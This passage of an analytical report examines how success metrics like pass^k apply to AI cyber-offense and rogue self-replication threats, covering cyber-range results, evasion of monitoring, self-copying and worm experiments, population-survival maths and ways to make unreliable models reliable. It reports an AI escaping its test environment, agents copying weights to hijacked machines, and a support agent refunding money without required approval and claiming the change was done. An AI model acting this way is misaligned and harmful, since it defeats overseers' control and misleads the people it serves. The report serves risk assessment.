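If four hard steps caused all the failures, going from 30% to 60% would mean cutting the failure rate at each of them from 26% to 12%. The overall result is the same as with 32 equal steps, but when a few steps cause most failures, a new model that solves one of them could improve suddenly, and a company that strengthens its defenses at one of them could stop many attacks. An average failure rate over all 32 steps would hide both possibilities.

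Separate tests of single tasks didn't predict the result either. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's other cyber tests, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimated that each task would take an expert at least eight hours. With up to 40 times as many tokens, the model failed in 4 of 10 runs on a range that would take an expert about 20 hours. Multiplying its success rates on the single tasks would have given a predicted success rate of 100% on the range.

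### When an attacker needs several intrusions

A complete run of The Last Ones requires success at all 32 steps, so the 60% completion rate already accounts for failures at any step. Raising that rate to the 32nd power would count those failures twice. Raising it to a power is appropriate only if the threat requires several complete intrusions.

The table shows some threats for a model that completes exactly 60% of intrusions, assuming the attempts are independent. The second and third results differ slightly from the estimates for 6 successes in 10 because the success rate here is known.

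| What the attacker needs | Chance |
|---|---|
| One company, one attempt | 60% |
| One company, three attempts, with no penalty for failure | 94% |
| Three particular companies, one attempt at each | 22% |
| Any three of ten companies, one attempt at each | 99% |

Only the third threat calls for an all-of-k calculation. An example is an attempt to shut down three power companies at once so that none could cover for the others. Even then, pass^3 on one range is the wrong figure, because the companies would have different networks. The assessor would need a success rate for each network and would have to account for links between them, such as a vulnerable product that all three companies used.

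Most accounts of severe cyberattacks involve a single victim or as many victims as possible. In those cases, the completion rate for a whole intrusion is already a strict enough measure, and pass^k would understate the threat.

### Scenarios solved once and scenarios solved reliably

Results from one range can't show how a model's success varies between networks. The testing company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. The system cards give results for two earlier OpenAI models.

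| Model | Solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 10 | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |

The last column is each model's total divided by the number of scenarios it solved. Unsolved scenarios add nothing to the total, so Astra's 59% over ten scenarios becomes about 66% over the nine it solved.

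A best-of-k score would have greatly overstated GPT-5.4's reliability. The model solved nearly half of the scenarios at least once, but even on those it failed about three-quarters of its attempts. Astra's two scores are proportionally much closer, and the share of successful attempts on solved scenarios has risen with each model. The comparison is approximate because the set of scenarios changed slightly after GPT-5.4 and the number solved at least once depends on how many attempts Irregular allowed.

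Astra's pass^3 on these scenarios could be anywhere from about 25% to just under 59%. The lower figure applies if it succeeds 66% of the time on each of the nine, and the higher one if it nearly always solves some and rarely solves the rest. An attacker targeting one of the easy networks could depend on the model if its success rates are that uneven, but would often see it fail if they are all 66%. The success rate on each scenario would be enough to calculate the actual figure.

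Irregular's results also include FrontierCyber, a test where a single success is the right standard. In it, models try to break into real software and devices with no planted weakness. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. An attacker could reuse such a flaw against many targets until it was patched, regardless of how many other challenges Astra failed. But Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

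### A network with no planted way in

By the end of 2026, the leading models could succeed every time on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this range as a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route that the designers deliberately left open. AISI took five months to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design.

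GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests from 10 to 13 November. That was seven months after the first Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 runs.

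An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI reported the run separately from the completed ones. If AISI had counted the run as a failure, the model's estimated pass^12 would have been zero.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this range, so the usual warning that best-of-k scores overstate reliability doesn't apply here. The results are still compatible with a success rate as low as 78%, at which pass^3 would be 47%, but they rule out a model that succeeds only occasionally.

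Reliability on one network doesn't guarantee reliability on others. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs of Zero Energy but failed 41% of attempts on Irregular's scenarios. The two tests also differ in their goals and settings, so we can't attribute the gap to the networks alone. Still, the gap shows why an assessor shouldn't treat the success rate on one range as the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen company.

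Two models with the same completion rate may also differ in how dangerous they are. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both score 100% on a range where nobody is looking for intruders, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours, at median costs of $168 and $429. If defenders had a 2% chance of discovering an intruder in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 73% chance of remaining undiscovered for its median time, and GPT-6 Astra would have a 42% chance.

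Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. Zorz lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off one set of built-in Windows protections for technical reasons, the software lacked patches from September onwards, and the goal was narrow. A network configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the results mostly concern what happens after an intruder has a foothold. If a model had a 50% chance of gaining that foothold, it would have at most a 50% chance of completing the whole attack, even if it never failed afterwards.

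Other conditions may have understated the models' abilities. The models had no human help, and a larger budget or better tools might have improved the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, as were those for the American closed models in the test with Kimi K3, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do.

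### The skill that has improved least

AISI's range results therefore don't measure the ability to avoid discovery, which was half of what OpenAI meant by consistency. Irregular tests part of this ability with short challenges on getting past monitoring and defensive controls. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on these challenges was 52%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 51%. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in March, although Irregular may not have given it exactly the same challenges. Astra succeeded every time on Irregular's other short challenges, which cover exploiting flaws and attacking simulated networks.

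The models have therefore improved slowly at evasion, even as they went from failing most long attack scenarios to succeeding at most of them. If an attack required five different evasion tasks like these, with one attempt at each, a model with a 52% average would complete it only about 4% of the time. The real chance could be much higher against a company whose defences resemble the challenges the model can already do. It would also be higher if the attacker could practise privately against a copy of those defences.

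A poor evasion score is some reassurance for an organisation that watches its network closely and can act within hours, but it means little for one that doesn't read its alerts. An undefended range may be a fairly realistic test for an organisation like that.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports of real attacks show what AI systems have done, but seldom how often they failed. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in autumn 2025 as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. The report, from a consultancy with a large cybersecurity business, also covers a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. Like a single success on a cyber range, each case is good evidence of capability. But neither account includes the number of failed attempts,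 which is needed to calculate a success rate.

The consultancy adds that people now tend to step in only at critical decision points in an intrusion. Even this limited role can make an attack more reliable, because a person who checks the AI's results at those points can discard a false lead or have the model try again. An error that would have ended a fully automated attack then only causes a delay.

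The NCSC's warnings give a better picture of ordinary attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By 24 November the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes it as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The speed, scale and persistence of the attacks had changed, and they cost less.

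The NCSC describes a rise in the number of attempts more than in the chance that each one succeeds. As with fraud, the harm depends on the total number of successes. If AI makes attempts ten times cheaper, a criminal who spends the same amount can expect ten times as many victims, even if reliability doesn't improve. Persistent attackers also make further attempts against the same companies.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point about scale at the launch of the agency's annual report on 3 November. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Horne attributes the danger to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit in far greater numbers, not to new methods of attack. The Zero Energy results suggest this may change, because AISI saw the Astra models do original security research to get through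 it, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. The NCSC responded to the result on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in AI has changed the risk for every organisation.

The catastrophic scenarios in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra differ in how much consistency they require. One is the development of an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system. Most of that work can happen in private, where a single success is enough, so best-of-k scores are the relevant measure. The others are the disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into the international financial system. Both would probably involve long operations inside networks that people are monitoring. The chance of completing those attacks depends on the evasion skills that have barely improved and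 on defenders, whom the published ranges don't yet include.

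## Applying the measure to sustained autonomous operation

An intruder can stop after stealing the data or shutting down the network, but an AI system that runs without human support has to keep its computers on, its bills paid and its accounts open for as long as the threat lasts, which could be weeks or months. Pass^k is the natural measure for a single system, because one fatal mistake on any day ends the operation. It is a poorer fit for a system that can copy itself, which may lose most of its copies and still carry on.

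### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR described this threat in a November 2024 post, which Longterm Wiki summarises. The post calls AI agents "rogue" if no person or organisation controls them. It builds on METR's earlier idea of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the skills an agent needs to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and cope with new problems. To become dangerous in this way, rogue agents would have to:

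- start running outside anyone's control;
- earn or steal money;
- obtain computing hardware and run more copies on it;
- keep the authorities from shutting them down;
- grow numerous enough to do serious harm.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. Agents that captured 5% of the market in business email scams, where criminals trick companies into sending them payments, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy hardware from shops or rent it through shell companies. If the agents had expert security skills, the authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down their hidden computing clusters. But METR's researchers disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum skills would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 data-centre chips.

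Most failures along this pathway do not end the operation. A scam that earns nothing wastes some time, and an agent with savings can survive the closure of a bank account. A lone system ends if it loses its last running computer and cannot restart elsewhere. This could happen if someone discovers it or if it cannot pay its rent. If the model's weights are public, another person can start a new copy, so the wider threat may outlast that system.

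An autonomous agent has to succeed every time at staying in operation, but not at earning money or finding hardware. Its income from scams depends on its average success rate, as with other fraud, and when looking for hardware it can usually try again after a refusal.

### One system over 90 days

If a single system has a fixed chance of avoiding a terminal failure each day, and the days are independent, its chance of lasting 90 days is the daily chance raised to the 90th power. This is pass^90 with one day as the trial.

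| Chance of getting through each day | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 16% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 74% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 64% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 91% | 69% |

A system with a 2% daily failure rate has only a 16% chance of lasting three months. Reducing the rate to 0.5% raises the chance to 64%. The real risk probably changes over time, like the hazard rates discussed earlier, and may be highest while the system is setting itself up.

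Only failures that end the operation for good belong in this calculation. A model that gets one task in 50 wrong can correct most of its mistakes the next day, so it doesn't have a 2% daily chance of ending. Spare equipment also helps. Suppose the system runs on two servers, each with a 2% daily chance of shutdown, and can replace a lost server by the next day. The chance of losing both on the same day is only 0.04%, which raises the system's chance of lasting 90 days from 16% with one server to 96% with two. This only works if the two shutdowns are unrelated, because a second server doesn't help if one unpaid bill closes both.

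An evaluator would need a lot of evidence to establish such a low daily failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a system gets through at least 99.5% of days without a terminal failure takes 598 days of operation with none. The evaluator could collect those days from several systems running at once, but would then learn little about risks that build up over months.

### Simulated businesses

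The longest tests of continuous operation put a model in charge of a simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave the model a single vending machine to stock and manage. One run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, lasted only about 18 simulated days. The model acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so its attempts to restock failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model emailed a complaint about unauthorised charges.

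The model could have recovered from its original mistake by waiting for the delivery. Instead, its reaction to the late order ended the business. A test of single tasks, such as placing an order or filling the machine, would have missed this failure.

The follow-up, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who work against the model, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models run online shops. Other benchmarks simulate a supermarket and a start-up company. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that these tests mainly score the accumulated economic outcome, such as the money left at the end.

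The average of those final balances can hide how often the business failed. Suppose one model finishes every run with $4,000, while another finishes half its runs with $8,000 and the rest with nothing. Both average $4,000. If each had to support itself, the first would always survive the year and the second would survive only half the time. But if a group of copies shared their earnings, the two models would be about equally useful. Publishing the result of every run would let an assessor calculate both the average and the survival rate.

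Even a year without a terminal failure is limited evidence. If the daily risk is constant, one such 365-day run shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of lasting 90 days is at least 48%. Five such runs would raise that lower bound to 86%.

These simulations also leave out much of the threat. The model runs a legal business that its owner wants to succeed, and nobody is trying to shut it down. The same was true of the real shop that Claude managed in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025.

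### From separate tasks to working copies

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tested the skills needed for replication separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes RepliBench's 20 task families as covering four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, setting up the model on new computers, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families.

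That result shows occasional success, since a task with a pass@10 of 50% may have a single-attempt success rate of only 6.7%. A model with that rate at one task from each of the four areas would complete all four in a row about once in 50,000 tries. It would do far better if it could safely retry each task, but RepliBench did not combine the tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that combining such capabilities over long periods in the real world was beyond the systems of the time.

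*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares RepliBench with another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, in which a model copied itself onto a computer it already had access to. The review rates RepliBench as weak evidence against autonomous replication and the Pan study as weak evidence for it, and finds that neither showed sustained replication past realistic obstacles. That is a fair reading of the two studies, but later experiments have supplied some of the missing evidence.

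Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade required the model to break into the other computer first. It had to find a flaw in a web application, take control of the machine, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to respond. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves, while Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they can't access their own.

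| Model | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

These are average success rates for one attempt. They rose quickly, with Claude going from 6% to 81% in nine months. For the Qwen models, whose weights are public, the rates without refusals are more relevant.

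The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each later test started from a machine that an earlier attempt had taken over, so the rates can be multiplied to give a chance of about one in 1,000 of completing all three steps with one attempt at each. Qwen3.6-27B completed a three-step chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. That one chain shows only that the model can sometimes succeed, and the targets were easy, with a single flaw each and no further defences.

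In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, letting it run for seven days each time. The worm ran an open-weight model on hijacked machines that had graphics processors, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those machines. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations.

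This score is an average too, but it measures how far the worm's whole population spread over a week without human help. The paper reports that it reached 20.4 ± 3.2 machines. If 3.2 is the standard deviation, every run must have reached at least eight machines, so none died out near the start. The experiment gives less evidence about whether the worm could stay hidden, because the researchers deliberately gave it no way to hide its activity.

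Replication may not need powerful hardware either. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

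In one of these tests, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, as Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. This 80% is an average over trials, though a trial counted as a success only if the model reached every device. With only five trials, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 28% to 99.5%. Saxton adds that the result is an upper bound because the devices had no password on the port the model used. On real hardware, 15 networked TV boxes ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day.

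None of these experiments included anyone trying to remove the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a closer scenario, in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of the agent's services to reclaim resources. A test like that could measure the daily chance of survival directly if the evaluator ran it long enough and recorded when each system stopped.

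### Why individual copies can be unreliable

The strongest objection to using pass^k here is that a population can last even if most of its members don't. Suppose that at each step, each copy independently either fails, with probability 0.4, or becomes two, with probability 0.6. This is a branching process, which mathematicians also use to study whether a family name or a new infection will die out.

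Let e be the probability that all the descendants of one copy eventually die out. This can happen in two ways. The copy may fail at once, with probability 0.4. Or it may become two, with probability 0.6, after which both new lines have to die out, with probability e². So

e = 0.4 + 0.6e².

The equation has two solutions, e = 1 and e = 2/3. Before the first step, the probability that the line has died out is zero. Substituting zero into the right-hand side gives 0.4, the probability of extinction by the first step, and substituting 0.4 gives 0.496, the probability by the second. These probabilities keep rising towards 2/3 and never pass it, so e is 2/3. One copy therefore founds a lasting population with probability 1/3.

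Ten copies fail to leave a lasting population only if all ten lines die out. The probability of that is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, so ten copies succeed 98% of the time. Pass^10, the chance that all ten double at the first step, is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. An assessor who relied on pass^10 would dismiss a population that is almost certain to last.

For any chance of doubling p above one half, e = (1 − p)/p. If p is one half or less, the population always dies out eventually, no matter how many copies it starts with.

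| Chance that a copy doubles | All ten double at the first step | One copy founds a lasting population | Ten copies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 51% | 0.1% | 4% | 33% |
| 55% | 0.3% | 18% | 87% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 33% | 98% |
| 80% | 11% | 75% | Over 99.99% |

The important quantity is therefore the average number of copies each one makes before it is lost. A small improvement can matter a great deal if it raises that average from just below one to just above one.

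The same method applies to a system that can survive between copies. Suppose a copy has a 2% chance of being lost each day and a 10% chance of making another copy. About five out of six of these events are then new copies, and putting 5/6 into the formula gives an extinction probability of one fifth. A single copy has a 16% chance of lasting 90 days itself, but an 80% chance of founding a population that lasts indefinitely.

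Low success rates at replication are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker may keep the machine it is running on when a break-in fails. If each attempt has a 6% chance of producing a copy, as on Air and colleagues' third target, and a 1% chance of losing the existing copy, the population has an 83% chance of lasting. If the chance of loss is also 6%, the population has no chance of lasting.

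### When copies fail together

The 98% figure holds only if the copies fail independently, but copies of one model share its weaknesses, and repeated runs at one task usually end the same way. If all ten copies always succeeded or failed together, their chance of lasting five steps would be 0.6^5, or about 8%, and they would be certain to die out eventually.

In a less extreme case, nobody knows how hard the environment is. Suppose every copy has the same chance of doubling, and that chance is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. The average is still 60%, but ten copies will almost certainly found a lasting population at 80% and never will at 40%. Their overall chance is therefore 50% instead of 98%, and adding more copies doesn't help.

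Copies may also all depend on one thing that can fail, such as accounts at the same company or a single flaw they use to get into new machines. The daily-survival calculation then applies to that shared dependency. If there is a 2% chance each day that something removes every copy at once, the population has at most a 16% chance of lasting 90 days, however large it is. Guan and colleagues' worm had a partial weakness of this kind, because copies on small devices relied on infected machines with graphics processors. It could reduce that risk by taking over more of those machines, and it devised different attacks for different targets, so patching one flaw would not have stopped it.

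*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of agents that share discoveries, so larger groups are more likely to break into new machines. If each success adds κ new agents per existing agent, and a fraction μ of agents is lost in the same period, the average population grows only if the chance of success is above μ/κ. That threshold is the same for any number of agents when they don't collaborate, but when they do, a small population may shrink while a larger one running the same model grows.

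In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to grow. Each doubling of the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, but a population of more than 463 would still grow. A laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would see no danger. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. They don't claim that any existing population is near the threshold.

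Their equation describes average growth, which can be misleading when all the agents succeed or fail together. Suppose a population loses 20% of its agents each period, and a joint attempt with a 25% chance of success adds as many agents as there were at the start of the period. On average, the population grows by 5% per period. But in a typical four periods, with one success and three failures, it shrinks to about 92% of its starting size (1.8 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.92). The average grows because a few populations succeed unusually often.

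### Limited resources and a coordinated response

A population can't keep doubling forever. Guan and colleagues' worm had only 33 machines to attack, and Crawley and Tanaka state that their model assumes computers and stolen credentials don't become scarce. As easy targets run out, the chance of making another copy falls until copies are lost as fast as they are added. A population that levels off at ten could easily die out by chance, while one in the thousands could last a very long time.

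How soon that happens depends on the hardware a copy needs. Air and colleagues gave every target a powerful graphics processor, which most hacked computers don't have. Cheap devices are far more common, but a population running on them would work slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect its size to double over days. Survival alone doesn't make such a population dangerous. If the harm required months of work, each short-lived copy would have to pass on its progress before it was lost.

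A thousand copies committing fraud will also produce more complaints, unusual payments and network traffic than one, so the chance of losing each copy probably rises as the population grows. Banks, cloud companies and model providers can act against many copies at once. If the copies run from public weights on scattered private machines, the model provider can't act against them, and Zhou and Freeman note that there would be no central point to shut off.

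Suppose a response begins when there are 1,000 copies. If it lowers the chance of doubling from 60% to 45%, the population will die out, but the expected number of copies takes 66 steps to fall below one. Lowering the chance to 20% reduces that to eight steps. If a step takes a week, the decline takes about 15 months in the first case and about two months in the second.

A one-off clean-up could fail even if it were thorough. If it had a 99% chance of finding each of the 1,000 copies, it would find them all only about once in 23,000 attempts, and would leave ten on average. If conditions then returned to what they were, ten copies would have a 98% chance of restarting a lasting population. The defenders therefore have to keep the chance of doubling below one half until the last copy is gone.

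## Checking whether an unreliable model can be made reliable

A pass^k score describes a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of tries. Someone who wants better results can change any of these, or the model itself. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks a support agent to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 trials, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller the change was done. After 50 steps of further training on other tasks, the model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 trials. Of the benchmark's 507 business tasks, the model passed 38 in all 20 trials before the further training and 107 after it.

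An attacker could try to make an unreliable model reliable by checking its work and retrying, taking a vote among several answers, having a person correct it, or training it further. Each remedy needs something the attacker may not have.

### Checking and retrying

An attacker who can recognise a success in private can keep trying until one comes. Most checks are imperfect, though. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the check accepts all right work but also a share f of wrong work. If the attacker uses the first attempt that the check accepts, the chance that it is right is

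p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p at 60%, the result depends mostly on f:

| Wrong work that the check accepts | Accepted work that is right | Ten such stages in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (no check) | 60% | 0.6% |
| 67% | 69% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 94% | 52% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 94% |

In 67% of the failed business trials that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had changed the database, finished normally and received no error message from its last tool call. Checking for those three signs would be barely better than no check. Li and colleagues could catch the failures because they knew what the database should contain at the end, which an attacker often won't know. But an attacker who runs an exploit against a private copy of a program can see directly whether the exploit works.

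The check also has to come before any step that can't be undone. Checking the hotel's records after the conversation would reveal the unauthorised refund, but the money would already be gone. An agent that worked on a copy of the records first could discard the mistake.

Retrying is more useful if the model learns what went wrong. *Seq@K* (2026) compares five independent attempts (pass@5) with five sequential attempts in which the model gets feedback as it goes. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from four extra independent attempts had almost no correlation with the gain from four extra sequential ones (−0.08). An evaluator therefore can't use pass@5 to predict how much a model would benefit from feedback, and has to test it directly.

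### Voting

Voting doesn't need a check. The attacker asks the model the same question several times and uses the most common answer. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the answers are independent, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%.

That raises the chance of passing ten stages in a row from 11% to 55%. If each answer is right less than half the time, voting can lower the success rate. The table assumes all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

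| One answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Ten stages, one answer each | Ten stages, majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.96% | 11% | 55% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the wrong votes were scattered over many different answers, the right one could still come first with 40% of the vote.

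Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra mostly got the same questions wrong on every attempt, so voting would hardly have raised its score. An average success rate can hide voting's failure on some tasks. If a model has success rates of 90% on one task and 40% on another, taking the majority answer from five attempts would raise the first rate to 99% and lower the second to 32%, but the average would stay at about 65%.

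An attacker can hold the vote in private and carry out only the winning action, so voting adds no risk of discovery. But voting works only if someone can tell when two answers agree, and two working exploits may share almost no code.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined voting with an extreme division of labour. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. On their own, the leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

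The team used a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected several replies for each move and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. It threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

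If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

This is because swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that the right answer wins gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds in favour of the right answer.

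If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the error rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short replies, the chance of getting through a million steps without voting would be practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. Even if one vote in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give a 98% chance. The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, now old model.

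Few tasks are as well suited to this method:

- The prompt included a complete strategy, so the model never had to plan.
- The steps were about equally hard.
- A short description of the position contained everything the next call needed.
- Two answers either matched exactly or didn't, which made votes easy to count.
- The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the lead before paying for the full run.

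Dividing the work so finely was essential. At 99% accuracy per move, a reply containing 500 moves would be entirely right less than 1% of the time, so hardly any two replies would agree.

A single hard step can also ruin the whole task. If the model were right only 40% of the time at one of the million steps, and the wrong votes agreed, voting until one answer led by three would produce the right answer only 23% of the time. Even in this uniform puzzle, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues found that wrong votes fell on the same steps more often than chance would predict. In a real intrusion, the steps differ far more, and the network may change in response to the intruder. Voting could still help with parts of the work, such as choosing the next command.

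### Correction by a human operator

Suppose a model has to take 20 actions, each with a 10% chance of a mistake that ends the attack. It would get through all 20 about 12% of the time. If an operator caught three-quarters of the mistakes before they took effect, the chance would rise to 60%.

The operator needs enough time and expertise to spot a mistake, and must control what the model can do. In the hotel example, company policy required a human check, but the model could skip it. The model can't as easily bypass a person who enters the commands. Expertise may be the harder requirement. In the 2025 biology trial, novices with AI completed the whole sequence no more often than novices without it. One possible reason is that they couldn't tell when the model was wrong, although the trial didn't test this.

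If a person corrects the model's mistakes, the threat comes from a person with an AI assistant instead of an autonomous AI. The assessor then has to estimate how much more people can do with the model than without it, which the model's own pass^k doesn't measure. The number of attacks also depends on how many willing and competent people there are, and how many copies of the model each can supervise. An operator who reads every command may manage only one intrusion at a time, while one who steps in only at critical decisions could run many.

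### Training on occasional successes

In reinforcement learning with automatic grading, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. A model that solves a problem one time in 20 can therefore produce its own examples to learn from. In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether this training can do more than make existing successes more frequent.

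Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

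Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises this to 90% on nine of them but lowers it to zero on the tenth. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 81%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 90%. Pass^5 rises from almost zero to 53%, so the trained model would be far more useful for any of the nine problems it can still solve.

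Yue and colleagues also checked that the original models were not guessing. Among the hardest solvable problems in one set, the original model answered 25 correctly and gave at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that a model's reasoning ability after training is limited to what it could do before. If that were always true, an evaluator could use pass@k at a large k as an upper limit on what training could achieve.

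Some later results fit this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. But the paper also found a modest improvement in reasoning with longer training.

An early reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The trained models kept their lead under this scoring. But *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that the lead depends on how evaluators test the original model. Training appeared to add 36 points at 192 attempts when the original model had step-by-step thinking switched off. With thinking switched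 on in both models, the gain was 10 points in one training run and 2 in another, neither statistically significant, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from testing the original model without thinking.

### Gains beyond the original pass@k

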